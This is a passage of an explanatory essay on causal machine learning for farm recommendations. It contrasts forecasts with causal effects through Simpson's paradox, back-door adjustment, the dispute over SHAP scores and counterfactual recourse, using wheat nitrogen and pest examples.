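# Causal explanation of machine-learning recommendations, with farm advice as the main case

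## Background: predictions, recommendations and causal explanations

Machine learning uses computers to fit statistical models to data. Agriculture uses it mostly to forecast crop yields, water use, the arrival of pests and the like. A recommendation, by contrast, is advice to take one action over another, such as applying 200 kg of nitrogen per hectare instead of 150, and whoever receives it can reasonably ask why. A causal explanation answers by giving the effect of the action, such as how much more grain the higher rate would produce than the lower one on this kind of soil.

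Some researchers hold that ordinary machine learning cannot supply that reason. In agriculture, Vasileios Sitokonstantinou, now at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, and his colleagues have argued this in several papers. *Causal Machine Learning for Sustainable Agroecosystems* (Sitokonstantinou, Díaz Salas-Porras and colleagues, 2024) calls predictive machine learning "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and says that it cannot explain causes. The paper proposes causal machine learning, which combines the same pattern-finding software with causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. *Causal Machine Learning for Sustainable Agriculture* (Sitokonstantinou and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker claim that machine learning "often cannot explain" how interventions affect outcomes, and adds that it carries over unreliably from one region or style of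 farming to another. The word "often" is needed because the same fitted equation can serve as a forecast or as a causal estimate, depending on what its user can justifiably assume about how the data arose.

Tsoumas, Sitokonstantinou and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging causality and explainability in digital agriculture*, apply the idea to the cotton bollworm, a pest of Greek cotton. They write that digital agriculture relies almost solely on AI built on correlations, which predicts well but can do little else. They also claim that causal and explainable advice will earn farmers' trust and help them adopt practices that need less pesticide. The paper is a proposal with a first analysis of insect-trap data. It reports no test on farmers, so the claim about trust and adoption is still a hypothesis.

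The general argument is older than its application to farming. Pearl (1995) set out most of the formal tools in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, and later complained that machine-learning systems work almost exclusively in a "model-blind mode" and therefore cannot reason about interventions. That complaint predates today's large language models and best fits the kind of program discussed here, a forecaster fitted to field records.

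### What a forecast leaves out

Consider the nitrogen rate for winter wheat. Yield climbs as the rate goes up and then flattens, and the most profitable rate is the point where one more kilogram of nitrogen stops paying for itself. Wang and Yang (2026), in *Accurate prediction is not profitable advice*, write the profit from a rate N, in tonnes of grain per hectare, as

Y(N) − (b / 1000) × N

where Y(N) is the yield at that rate and b is the number of kilograms of grain that buys one kilogram of nitrogen. Profit peaks where the slope of the yield curve equals b/1000. The height of the curve drops out: add a tonne to the yield at every rate and the best rate stays where it was.

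So a model can predict yields well and still give bad advice. Wang and Yang show this with a measured yield curve from Broadbalk, a very long-running fertiliser experiment at Rothamsted in England, and two made-up predictions of it. One prediction misses by 1.50 t/ha at every fertiliser rate but has the right slope, so it leads to exactly the right advice. The other stays within about a quarter of a tonne of the measured yields but bends too gently, so it recommends 50 kg/ha too much fertiliser and loses 0.11 t/ha of profit. Across six models they trained, accuracy in predicting yield had almost no relation to the profit lost by following the advice (a rank correlation of 0.09). Six models are few for a correlation, but the algebra is enough to show that accurate yield predictions don't guarantee good advice.

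The right recommendation also depends on prices. Between January 2020 and January 2023 the British price ratio b rose from 4.1 to 10.7, which lowered the median most profitable rate on the Broadbalk curves from 219 to 174 kg/ha. This change in advice did not require any change in the yield forecasts. A recommendation therefore needs an estimate of what each available action would do and a way of valuing the results.

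The Broadbalk plots receive fixed nitrogen rates every year, regardless of the soil's condition. On ordinary farms, someone chooses the rate based on the condition of the field. Pearl opens with a similar case from the statistician William Cochran, in which farmers fumigate the soil of oat fields against eelworms and insist on choosing which plots to treat. They choose based on last year's infestation, which nobody measured and which is closely correlated with this year's. The fumigated plots therefore start with more eelworms than the others, so a plain comparison of yields will make the fumigant look worse than it is, and collecting more records of the same kind does not correct this.

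The trap data from Greece seem to have the same problem. Tsoumas and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how catches changed on sprayed plots with how they changed on unsprayed ones. Spraying was associated with fewer bollworms in 2021 and 2022 but with more in 2019 and 2020. They suspect that the 2019 and 2020 results arose because some farmers sprayed at the wrong time on plots where the pest was already growing faster, and others sprayed without reporting it, so their plots were counted as unsprayed. A causal inference method such as difference-in-differences gives a causal answer only when its assumptions hold.

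### Seeing, doing and imagining

Causal inference distinguishes three kinds of question that everyday language runs together. *Position* (Karimi, 2026), which argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise", sorts them by Pearl's standard ladder. Association concerns seeing, such as what yield to expect on a field where one observes a high nitrogen rate. Intervention concerns doing, such as what yield would follow if someone set the rate to high. Setting X to x from outside, rather than letting its usual causes determine it, is written do(X = x). A counterfactual concerns a particular past case, such as what a field that got the high rate and yielded 7 tonnes would have yielded that year with the low rate. Forecasting relies on association, but advice depends on the effects of an intervention. A farmer who asks after the harvest whether the fertiliser was worth it is asking a counterfactual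 question.

An invented example shows the differences. Of 200 wheat fields, half have poor soil and half have good soil. The farmers know which fields are poor and try to compensate with fertiliser, so they apply the high rate to 90 of the 100 poor fields and only 10 of the 100 good ones.

| Soil | Nitrogen | Fields | Yield (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Low | 10 | 5 |
| Poor | High | 90 | 7 |
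| Good | Low | 90 | 8 |
| Good | High | 10 | 9 |

The heavily fertilised fields average (90 × 7 + 10 × 9) / 100 = 7.2 t/ha. The lightly fertilised ones average (10 × 5 + 90 × 8) / 100 = 7.7 t/ha. Nitrogen appears to reduce yield by 0.5 t/ha, although the heavily fertilised fields yielded more on both soils. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Both 7.2 and 7.7 are sound forecasts. For a heavily fertilised field picked at random in this district, 7.2 is the best guess at its yield, as long as farmers keep choosing as they do now. But it is a mistake to read the difference between the two numbers as the effect of nitrogen, because soil is a confounder. It affects both the action (how much nitrogen a farmer applies) and the outcome (yield), which creates an association between them that is separate from any effect of the nitrogen.

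### From a causal graph to an effect

A causal model is a set of variables with a statement of which ones directly change which others, and by how much where that is known. A causal graph shows the model as a drawing, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. The wheat example needs three arrows: from soil to yield, from nitrogen to yield, and from soil to nitrogen, because farmers look at the soil before deciding on nitrogen. Pearl stresses that leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than including one. In this graph, soil is the only variable with arrows to both nitrogen and yield, so drawing it this way means assuming that farmers' skill, drainage and sowing date do not influence both. Pearl's method takes such assumptions as given and determines whether they are enough to calculate an effect from the available data. People who know the subject have to judge whether the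 assumptions are true.

Behind each arrow stands a structural equation, which gives the value of a variable as a function of its direct causes and a disturbance, a catch-all for whatever the model omits. Pearl leaves the form of these functions open, but the example is simple enough to write out. Let S be 1 for good soil and 0 for poor, and N be 1 for the high rate and 0 for the low:

N = f(S, e₁)

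Y = 5 + 3S + 2N − SN + e₂

The disturbance e₁ represents other influences on a farmer's choice, such as a late delivery, and e₂ represents other influences on yield and has an average of zero. The two must be independent, so any factor that would be part of both is a confounder and should be a separate variable in the graph.

The intervention do(N = 1) is defined as deleting the equation for N, replacing N with 1 in the other equations, and leaving everything else unchanged. (In 1995 Pearl wrote "set" where later work uses "do".) On the graph, this removes the arrow from soil to nitrogen, because the farmer's judgement of the soil no longer decides the rate. The soils are still half poor and half good, so the average yield under do(N = 1) is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.0 t/ha. Under do(N = 0) it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5 t/ha, so high nitrogen raises the average yield by 1.5 t/ha.

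Nobody ran an experiment to get that number. It came out of the farmers' own records by what Pearl calls back-door adjustment. A back-door path between an action and an outcome is one that starts with an arrow pointing into the action; here it runs from nitrogen back to soil and on to yield. A set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion if it blocks every such path and if the action affects none of the variables in it. When Z passes, the average outcome under the intervention is

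E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, Z = z] × P(Z = z), summed over the values z.

The formula averages the outcome for action x within each group, then weights each group by its share of all fields. The misleading average of 7.2 differs from the causal 8.0 only in its weights. It weights the yields of 7 and 9 by 90 to 10, because that is how the farmers distributed the fertiliser between the groups, while the adjusted figure weights them equally.

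The criterion's condition on variables that the action affects is easy to overlook. Suppose someone had also recorded how green the leaves were in June. Nitrogen makes leaves greener, and greener leaves produce more grain, so comparing equally green fields would hide part of nitrogen's effect on yield. Including every available variable in the analysis can badly bias a causal estimate, even though it often does no harm to a forecast.

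The estimate of 1.5 depends heavily on 20 fields. Half the weight in the adjusted average for high nitrogen comes from the ten good-soil fields that got the high rate, and half the weight in the average for low nitrogen comes from the ten poor-soil fields that got the low rate. If the owners of those fields departed from local habit for a reason that also affects yield, the estimate is biased, and nothing in the table would show it. If the farmers had put the high rate on all 100 poor-soil fields, there would be no low-nitrogen yield on poor soil to put into the formula.

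Under some causal graphs, an effect can be estimated even though a confounder was not recorded. In the fumigation example, last year's eelworm count is missing, but under Pearl's graph, laboratory counts from before treatment, after treatment and the end of the season are enough to estimate the effect on yield. If the final count and the yield also share a hidden common cause, those data are no longer enough, and estimating the effect requires more measurements or an experiment.

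The counterfactual for a single field also requires an estimate of that field's own disturbance. Suppose a poor field with high nitrogen yielded 7.4 t/ha, which is 0.4 more than the equation gives for such fields. We attribute the extra 0.4 to the field's disturbance and add it to the equation's yield for a poor field with low nitrogen, which gives 5.4 t/ha. This assumes that whatever gave the field its extra 0.4 would have done so at the low rate too. No trial can check that for the same field and year, since the season happened only once.

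### When an effect counts as an explanation

An estimate of 1.5 t/ha supports a recommendation, but whether it also explains anything is a question for the philosophy of science. James Woodward's account of explanation suits causal machine learning best. Woodward (1997) holds in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that to explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed if someone had intervened on the conditions cited. A falling barometer predicts a storm very well but does not explain it, because air pressure drives both, and turning the dial by hand neither causes nor prevents bad weather. For this test, an intervention must affect the outcome only through the variable it changes, and it must not be correlated with other causes of the outcome.

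Woodward gives the example of a regression equation that predicts a plant's height from the fertiliser and water it received. If the plant would grow taller by the predicted amount when someone adds fertiliser, the equation explains its height. If the equation holds under no interventions, it may still summarise the data correctly, but it does not explain them. The agricultural papers draw the same distinction between describing and explaining, but their stronger wording goes too far, because a regression can also explain if its coefficients still hold under intervention. Of the two summaries of the same wheat records, only the adjusted one meets this condition.

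For Woodward, an equation can explain without being a law of nature. The plant equation will fail if someone heats the plant to 1,000 °C, but it still explains within the range where it holds. Invariance is the degree to which an equation keeps holding when someone changes the conditions. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use it to separate shallow explanations from deep ones. An equation in total water holds only for some ways of watering, since a plant that gets the whole season's water on the last day will not shoot up. An equation that takes the water week by week holds for more ways of watering and explains more. A theory of plant physiology would presumably go deeper still. Hitchcock and Woodward count the simple equation as only minimally explanatory, and an estimate of what an extra dose of nitrogen does to yield is about as explanatory.

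Other philosophers require more of an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), co-written by Woodward, describes a school for which explaining a result means laying out the mechanism, the parts and steps that produce it. A randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing how, and for this school that finding is not yet a mechanistic explanation. By the same standard, "high nitrogen adds two tonnes on poor soil" does not yet explain the gain. Woodward's looser standard seems the right minimum for advice, since the farmer is asking what will happen if the rate changes. But knowing why nitrogen works on these soils also gives someone a better chance of guessing whether it will work on the next farm or in a dry year.

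Regardless of that dispute, Woodward's test suggests a workable meaning for the vague term "scientifically grounded". Advice is scientifically grounded when it rests on stated assumptions and on a claim about an effect that an experiment could refute. "Raising the rate on these fields will add 1.5 t/ha on average" qualifies, but "Fields like yours tend to have high rates" does not, because it makes no claim about the effect of changing the rate.

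### Explaining the model and explaining the world

The question "why this advice?" can be a request for an explanation of the model (why the software produced its output) or an explanation of the world (why the recommended action would change the outcome in the field). Much of explainable AI, including the popular methods SHAP and LIME, explains the model. These two methods score how much each input contributed to an output.

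An explanation of a model's output and an explanation of a field's yield can contradict each other even when both are correct. Suppose we fit a forecaster to the 200 wheat fields with the nitrogen rate as its only input. For a heavily fertilised field, it predicts 7.2 t/ha rather than 7.7 because the nitrogen rate is high. That fully and correctly explains the software's output, but it is wrong as an explanation of the field's yield, which the nitrogen raised.

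The term "causal explanation" can refer to an explanation of the software or of the world. A neural network is itself a causal system, since one can intervene on its inputs or internal parts and watch the output change. Karimi therefore separates the causal model of the software from the causal model of the world. The first is for questions such as how the program weighs income, and the second is for questions such as why most successful loan applicants are men.

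Karimi proves that the true causal model of a system is both sufficient and necessary for answering six basic kinds of question about data, models and decisions. Necessity follows almost directly from the premises, because an answer counts as "accurate and complete" only if it matches what the true causal model implies, and a further assumption guarantees that any two different models disagree on at least one of the six. Karimi defends the result as an ideal to measure practice against, and grants that the true model is rarely available. The paper also concedes that explanations built on correlations may be enough when the aim is only to spot patterns, biases or anomalies. The advice a farmer could realistically get would come from an approximate causal model, and how useful it is would have to be tested empirically, since the theorem does not settle that.

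Tsoumas and colleagues' proposal mixes the two kinds of explanation. For long-term advice, they plan to estimate conditional effects, which are claims about the world. A conditional effect is the average effect of a practice among fields that share given characteristics (in the wheat example, 2 t/ha on poor soil and 1 t/ha on good). For advice within the season, they start from a model that forecasts the pest from satellite and weather data. They search for the smallest change in its inputs that would flip the forecast from "present" to "absent", and offer that change as the recommended action. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the output would have differed if an input had been different. It is true of the model, but whether it also holds for the cotton depends on whether the inputs cause the pest or, like the barometer, are only correlated with what they predict.

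*Translating causal models into environmental practice* (Sitokonstantinou, 2026) acknowledges that explanations of the world describe a field only as far as the chosen variables do. Studies of digital advice often record adoption as yes or no, though farmers follow part of the advice, try it on one corner of a field or adapt it to the risks they can bear. When satellite images stand in for farm records, the estimated effects cover only practices that leave traces satellites can detect.

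The case for causal advice thus depends on three questions. Is the advice better grounded, so that acting on it brings the promised result? Do the people who receive it understand it better? Is their trust in it calibrated, meaning that they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong? The most common failure of calibration is over-reliance, which means following wrong advice. Each question needs its own evidence, because a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, the statement "Fields with more nitrogen yield half a tonne less" is easy to understand and, with 200 fields behind it, easy to believe, but a farmer on poor soil who acted on it would lose two tonnes per hectare.

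## What feature scores and "what if" statements say about a field

Farm-advice tools often come with feature scores, such as SHAP or LIME scores, or with counterfactual explanations. Both explain the model, but readers can easily mistake them for explanations of the crop.

### How SHAP scores an input

SHAP gives each input a score for its share of the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction. If a model's predictions average 7 t/ha over all fields and it predicts 8 t/ha for one of them, the scores of that field's inputs sum to 1 t/ha. The rule for dividing the difference comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017.

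The calculation starts with every input hidden and reveals them one at a time. Each input gets credit for how far the expected output moves when its value appears. That movement depends on which inputs came before, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. For input j of a model with d inputs, the score is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S of the other inputs.

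Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S have been revealed. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) lists four properties of this rule, and no other rule has all four. Two of them are that the scores add up to the whole difference and that an input that never changes v scores zero.

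The formula doesn't define v(S), and this causes most of the problems. A program that expects seven numbers won't run on four, so analysts leave an input out by filling its slot with many values they judge plausible and averaging the outputs.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this matters with a two-input model, whose inputs have farming names here. Let x₁ be 1 if a sensor finds plenty of nitrogen in the leaves and 0 otherwise. Let x₂ be 1 if the farmer applied the high nitrogen rate and 0 otherwise. In the records, the two always match, and both are 1 in half of the fields. The model outputs x₁. For a field where both inputs are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average output, so there is 0.5 to divide between the inputs.

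One option is conditioning, which fills the empty slot with values from records that match the revealed input. All fields with high nitrogen have a high leaf reading, so revealing the nitrogen rate alone already moves the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Revealing the leaf reading alone does the same. Whichever input comes first takes all the credit and the other adds nothing, so the nitrogen rate scores

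φ₂ = ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

and the leaf reading also scores 0.25.

The other option, intervention, sets the revealed input to its value and draws the missing one from all the fields, whether they match or not. Revealing the nitrogen rate leaves the expected output at 0.5, because half of all fields have a high leaf reading. So the nitrogen rate scores 0 in both orders, and the leaf reading gets the full 0.5.

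### The dispute over missing inputs

Janzing and colleagues hold that intervention is the right rule. They separate an object's true features from the numbers entered into the program. Anyone can change one input and leave the others alone, so the missing values should come from the records without regard to the revealed ones. The only causal knowledge this requires is that a program's inputs cause its output. Conditioning gives the nitrogen rate, x₂, a score of 0.25 even though x₂ is not in the model, so under that rule a non-zero score doesn't show that the model uses the input.

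Lundberg and Lee proposed conditioning and used the interventional average as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argued that the theory itself should have used the interventional average instead of conditioning. Software has largely adopted the interventional approach. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used SHAP programs use intervention by default to fill in missing inputs.

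Conditioning still has supporters, because intervention runs the model on fields that do not exist. In the example, half of the calculation for the nitrogen rate uses fields with high nitrogen and a low leaf reading, and the records contain none. A model's output for such a field can be arbitrary. LIME, which makes many small changes to the inputs around one case and fits a linear equation to the resulting outputs, has the same weakness. Karimi points out that it changes the inputs independently and so produces cases that could not occur. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that conditioning and intervention agree only when all the inputs are independent, which soil, weather and management rarely are. They also cite a comparison of six scoring methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was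 below 0.5.

Heskes and colleagues reject both rules. Their causal Shapley values fill in the missing inputs with the values they would take if someone acted on the real field:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

This looks like the interventional rule, but the intervention is a change on the farm rather than a change to the model's input. If nitrogen raises the leaf reading, setting the rate to high makes the reading high too, and the nitrogen rate gets credit for that indirect effect. If a third factor drives both, setting the rate does not change the reading. Heskes and colleagues object that the usual interventional scores count only direct effects, so a root cause that works through other inputs gets no credit. In the example, the leaf reading gets all the credit, even though the farmer can choose only the nitrogen rate.

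| How the missing input gets its value | Leaf reading | Nitrogen rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Intervention on the program | 0.5 | 0 |
| Intervention on the field, if nitrogen raises the reading | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Intervention on the field, if a third factor drives both | 0.5 | 0 |
| Intervention on the field, with nitrogen always revealed before the reading it raises | 0 | 0.5 |

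The last row shows an "asymmetric" variant that reveals causes before their effects and so favours root causes. Heskes and colleagues think it suits chains of events with a clear order in time, but warn that it is sensitive to mistakes in the causal model.

Their test case was a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The usual interventional scores explained both predictions almost entirely by temperature. The causal scores also included the effect of season, and so distinguished a cool day in October from a mild one in December. To calculate them, the researchers had to specify that season affects weather, and decide whether the inputs in each related group were linked by a hidden common cause or by influencing each other. They left the question of whether such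 scores serve people better to later user studies.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026) objects that causal versions of SHAP require causal modelling, which is harder than training the classifier they are supposed to explain. That is a good reason not to use them for routine checks of a forecaster, but it matters less for recommendations, which need a causal model anyway.

The dispute is partly about which question to answer. Someone checking whether a lender's program uses an applicant's postcode should follow Janzing and colleagues, but there is reason to prefer the causal scores for finding out which facts about the field led to a forecast.

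### Correct scores and wrong conclusions

Each of these rules divides up the model's output, f(x), and the yield does not appear in the formula. For the nitrogen-only forecaster in the two-soil wheat example, every rule in the table gives high nitrogen a score of −0.25 t/ha, although the nitrogen helped.

Even when a model is accurate, the sign of a score can be misleading. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a model that predicts diabetes from a blood measurement and from how much carbohydrate the patient has just eaten. Both diabetes and a large meal raise the measurement, so the meal gets a negative score because it offers another explanation for a high value. The negative score does not mean that large meals protect against diabetes. Similarly, a model that diagnoses a root disease from yellow leaves and recent frost could give frost a negative score, since frost also turns leaves yellow.

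CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a model that correctly classified a brain scan as cancerous. An explanation tool showed that the model had relied on the patient's eyeball, which caused the output but not the tumour. This finding is valuable to whoever has to fix the model, but it does not explain the disease.

Under some conditions, though, the behaviour of a predictive model does reveal an effect in the world. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, found them by looking at the partial dependence plot, a common chart of how a model's output varies with one input. To draw it for nitrogen, one sets the rate to 100 kg/ha for every field in the records, leaves all other inputs as they are and averages the predictions, then repeats this at 110, 120 and so on. In symbols, for a model g with nitrogen rate n and other inputs C, the height of the curve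 is

E[ g(n, C) ], averaged over the values of C in all the records.

This is the back-door adjustment formula, with all the other inputs as the adjustment set. The curve therefore shows the causal effect of nitrogen on yield if the model predicts well and the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion. A good model of the two-soil fields, with both soil and nitrogen as inputs, would produce the correct averages of 6.5 and 8.0 t/ha.

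The criterion fails if a confounder is missing from the inputs, or if one of the inputs is a result of the action, such as a leaf reading that changes when nitrogen is applied. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show only direct effects on the output. It proposes a plot of total effects, in which changing one input also changes the others as it would in reality. Drawing that plot requires a causal model of the inputs.

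Zhao and Hastie tried the causal reading on house prices and air pollution in 506 areas around Boston. They had to assume that pollution affects none of the other inputs, such as crime and the age of the houses, and that those inputs block every back-door path. Curves from three kinds of model stayed roughly flat until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 on the data's scale, where prices dropped. Zhao and Hastie do not claim that the drop is causal, because confounders missing from the inputs could also produce it. The causal reading depends on their causal graph, which they say rests on their own judgement.

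### Feature scores in farm advice

In farming, these methods are most often used to explain crop recommendations. In *AgroXAI*, Turgut, Kök and Özdemir (2024) trained six kinds of model on a public table of 2,200 rows. Each row pairs seven measurements (nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium, temperature, humidity, pH and rainfall) with one of 22 crops. The best model, a random forest, predicted the right crop 99.24% of the time. They then explained its predictions with SHAP, LIME and ELI5.

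Two of their models recommended papaya for the same test case, with probabilities of 95.5% and 100%. ELI5 listed potassium, phosphorus and humidity as the main reasons for one model and phosphorus, pH and humidity for the other. Both lists may be accurate, even though papaya trees have the same needs in both cases, because each list describes a different model.

The table limits what we can learn about a field more than any explanation method does. It contains no yields, no prices and no record of what happened when a farmer planted one crop instead of another. A model trained on it learns which crop name goes with which conditions, so however accurate the model is, no scoring method can show from it how much a farmer would gain by switching from maize to rice. *A Study on Application of Model-Agnostic Explainable AI Techniques for Crop Recommendation* (2025) reports 99.55% accuracy with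 similar inputs, names rainfall, nitrogen and humidity as the most influential ones, and concludes that the system shows strong potential for real-world decision support. *Smart crop recommendation* claims that feature scores make its recommender "more transparent and reliable", but while scores can make it more transparent, they don't by themselves make its advice more reliable.

Pandey, Tewari and Laskar (2026), in *AgroSense 2.0*, go further and say that SHAP provides the "explanatory grounding necessary for real-world deployment". Their system combines soil photographs with a table of the same seven measurements and 22 crops. The SHAP scores come from a tree-based model of the table, but the network that combines the table with the photographs processes the measurements differently. The photographs and table rows also come from different places. During training, the software cycles through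 the table and pairs each photograph with the next row, a limitation that Pandey and colleagues acknowledge. They are encouraged that the scores match agronomic knowledge, for example in ranking potassium and temperature as the main drivers for coffee. Such a match is a reasonable sanity check on the model, but it does not test whether coffee would do well on a particular farm.

*An Input-Frugal Deep Learning Framework for Weather-Driven National Crop-Yield Forecasting* (2026), a study of Brazilian soybeans, warns that its SHAP values do not establish causal relationships between inputs and yields. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), by contrast, researchers on a Japanese rice project used SHAP scores to produce cultivation advice. They fitted a yield model, plotted the scores for 66 field-years and gave the plot to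 a language model, which wrote the advice and revised it over ten rounds. The plot shows how management dates, weather and soil nutrients moved the forecast. The advice is sound only if changing the dates or the nutrients would affect the yield in the same way, and the plot cannot establish that.

Turba Open Lab has been unusually careful about the same distinction. Morocco's official online service, Fertimap, recommends fertiliser rates based on a field's location, soil, crop and target yield. For their *Technical Report on the Turba Fertilizer Machine Learning Stack in Morocco*, Belgaid, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) collected Fertimap's recommendations for 132,017 combinations of crop and place, covering 44,096 locations, and trained models to imitate them. For wheat and barley, the models account for 99.9% of the variation in Fertimap's rates and differ from them by less than 0.07 kg/ha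 on average.

Suppose someone computed SHAP scores for a Turba model and found that the soil's phosphorus content accounted for most of a low phosphate recommendation. The scores could be an excellent explanation of Fertimap's recommendation, but they would contain no evidence about wheat, because the training data record what Fertimap recommended and not how any crop responded. Belgaid and colleagues say that the fit measures agreement with the reference recommendations and that none of their figures is evidence that the rates are agronomically optimal. They call for fertiliser experiments and field trials to test whether they are. They also cite earlier Moroccan work in which a yield model explained about 96% of the variation in randomly held-out records but only about 17% when tested on a different period, so even a model trained on real yields might not have shown whether the rates are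 optimal.

### From "what if" statements to actions

A counterfactual explanation looks more like advice than a list of scores does, because it describes a change. Turgut and colleagues use counterfactual explanations to suggest alternative crops. Software searches for the smallest change in the soil and weather values that would make the model recommend a different crop. The search may return a change the farmer can make, such as adding potassium, but it may equally well return one the farmer can't make, such as more rainfall.

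A change that looks feasible can also be useless. Suppose a model forecasts yield as 2 + 2L t/ha, where L is the percentage of nitrogen that a sensor reports in the leaves. A field with L = 2.5 gets a forecast of 7 t/ha. The counterfactual explanation is that the forecast would be 8 if L were 3. This is true, but recalibrating the sensor to show 3 would raise the forecast to 8 without changing the crop. Zhao and Hastie make the same point with a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how long they studied. The estimate may be good, but adding points to a grade does not change how long the student studied.

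Algorithmic recourse means counterfactual explanations that people are meant to act on, typically after a bank has refused them a loan. Karimi and co-workers proposed causal recourse in 2021. It searches over actions in the world instead of changes to the inputs, and uses a causal model to work out what else each action would alter. In Karimi's example, the software tells an applicant to get a higher degree. Studying takes years and affects salary, so the applicant will come back with a different age and income as well. On the wheat field, the search would consider applying nitrogen in spring and calculate the resulting leaf reading and any other inputs that the nitrogen affects.

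This repair is incomplete because it is still designed to improve the model's output. Suppose a late spray of nitrogen raises leaf nitrogen to 3% but comes too late to add any grain. The spray changes one of the model's inputs, and the forecast rises to 8 t/ha because the model learned from crops whose leaf nitrogen came from early feeding. The harvest is still 7 t/ha. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, criticise causal recourse for this reason. They require that the recommended action improve the underlying state, such as a loan applicant's ability to repay, and they design the decision system so that it still predicts accurately after people have acted on its advice. Their guarantee holds only if the causal knowledge is correct.

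Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, examine what happens when many people follow such advice and the lender retrains its model on the results. An applicant might open dummy credit-card accounts, which raise a credit score without making repayment any likelier. In their set-up, an action a changes the inputs by Gₓᵀa and the true outcome by G_yᵀa, where the matrices Gₓ and G_y come from a causal graph. The model is linear with weights w, and the software recommends the action with the largest gain in predicted score after subtracting its cost. That action is

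a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹ Gₓ w

where C describes the costs and κ sets how strongly people respond. G_y, the effect on the true outcome, is missing from this formula. It can influence the advice only through the weights, so Avasarala and colleagues retrain the model on the outcomes of its own recommendations until the weights settle down. They prove that this happens if people's responses are not too strong. In experiments on real and partly simulated credit data, taking the causal responses into account produced models that gave people less reason to manipulate inputs with no effect on repayment.

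The remedy is simpler for farm advice because a farmer gains nothing from a higher forecast alone, whereas a loan applicant benefits from acceptance even if nothing else improves. The search can therefore leave out the forecast and use each action's estimated effect on yield instead.

### Does explainable AI need the true causal model?

Karimi argues that problems like these all arise because researchers devise explanation methods without asking what a correct explanation would be. Karimi proposes the true causal model as the standard. The theorem covers six questions: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generated it, how a model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a particular decision, and why that decision would have differed with another input.

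The proof of sufficiency is short because a complete causal model determines every distribution, intervention effect and counterfactual needed to answer the six questions. The proof assumes a unique true model with no causal loops or unmeasured confounders. Necessity means only that any model that differs from the true one gives a wrong answer to at least one of the questions.

The theorem shows that answering every question correctly requires the true model, but it does not show how much of that model a particular piece of advice requires. A farmer deciding on a nitrogen rate has one question, and a model can answer it correctly while being wrong about, say, what determines the rainfall. A randomised experiment can estimate the average effect of nitrogen with hardly any causal model.

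The assumptions also leave out the hardest part of the work, which is that farm records usually lack some confounder, such as last year's eelworm count in Pearl's fumigation example. Analysts need to know how wrong an answer will be when the model is slightly wrong, and Karimi lists this among the open research questions.

For questions about the software, the situation is reversed, because anyone with a neural network's files can inspect its computation completely. Karimi agrees, and describes mechanistic interpretability, which traces how a network's internal parts produce its output, as a case of "successful, exact causal discovery". Yet people who have the complete file still ask for explanations, because nobody can follow billions of small steps. Karimi proposes grouping the steps into larger causal variables that people can understand, and so concedes that the true model, which is sufficient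 according to the theorem, is not sufficient for understanding. The proof of necessity is also weak here. It depends on confounding and reverse causation being obstacles to learning how a model turns inputs into outputs, but anyone who can run the program can set its inputs at will and observe the outputs, as Janzing and colleagues assume in their defence of SHAP.

In the section on opposing views, Karimi considers only one objection, that structural causal models may not match human intuition. People think about physical events in terms of objects and forces, and ask questions such as what a reasonable person would have done, which are hard to express as variables in an equation. Karimi replies that extra layers of abstraction may help, but grants that this is unsettled. Karimi does not discuss there the view that explanations without a causal model of the world are legitimate if people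 read them properly. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2025) defends a view of this kind. It treats an explanation as a statistic that summarises a complicated function and, like any statistic, needs careful interpretation. The crop recommenders fit this description well, since their SHAP scores may be good summaries of the models and the mistakes come from reading them as facts about agronomy.

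A narrower causal position is less open to these objections. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses Pearl's ladder to match claims about language models to the evidence they require. Observing a model's behaviour supports claims about association, but only interventions support claims about cause and effect. By that standard, changing a yield model's inputs and recording how its forecast changes supports a causal claim about the forecast. A claim that more nitrogen will raise the yield itself requires either an experiment on fields or a defensible causal graph of the farm.

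## Drawing and checking a causal model of a farm

Back-door adjustment starts from a finished causal graph and takes its arrows as given. For a farm, those arrows can come from agronomists and farmers, crop simulators, field experiments, algorithms that search records for causal structure and, more recently, language models.

### Agronomists and farmers

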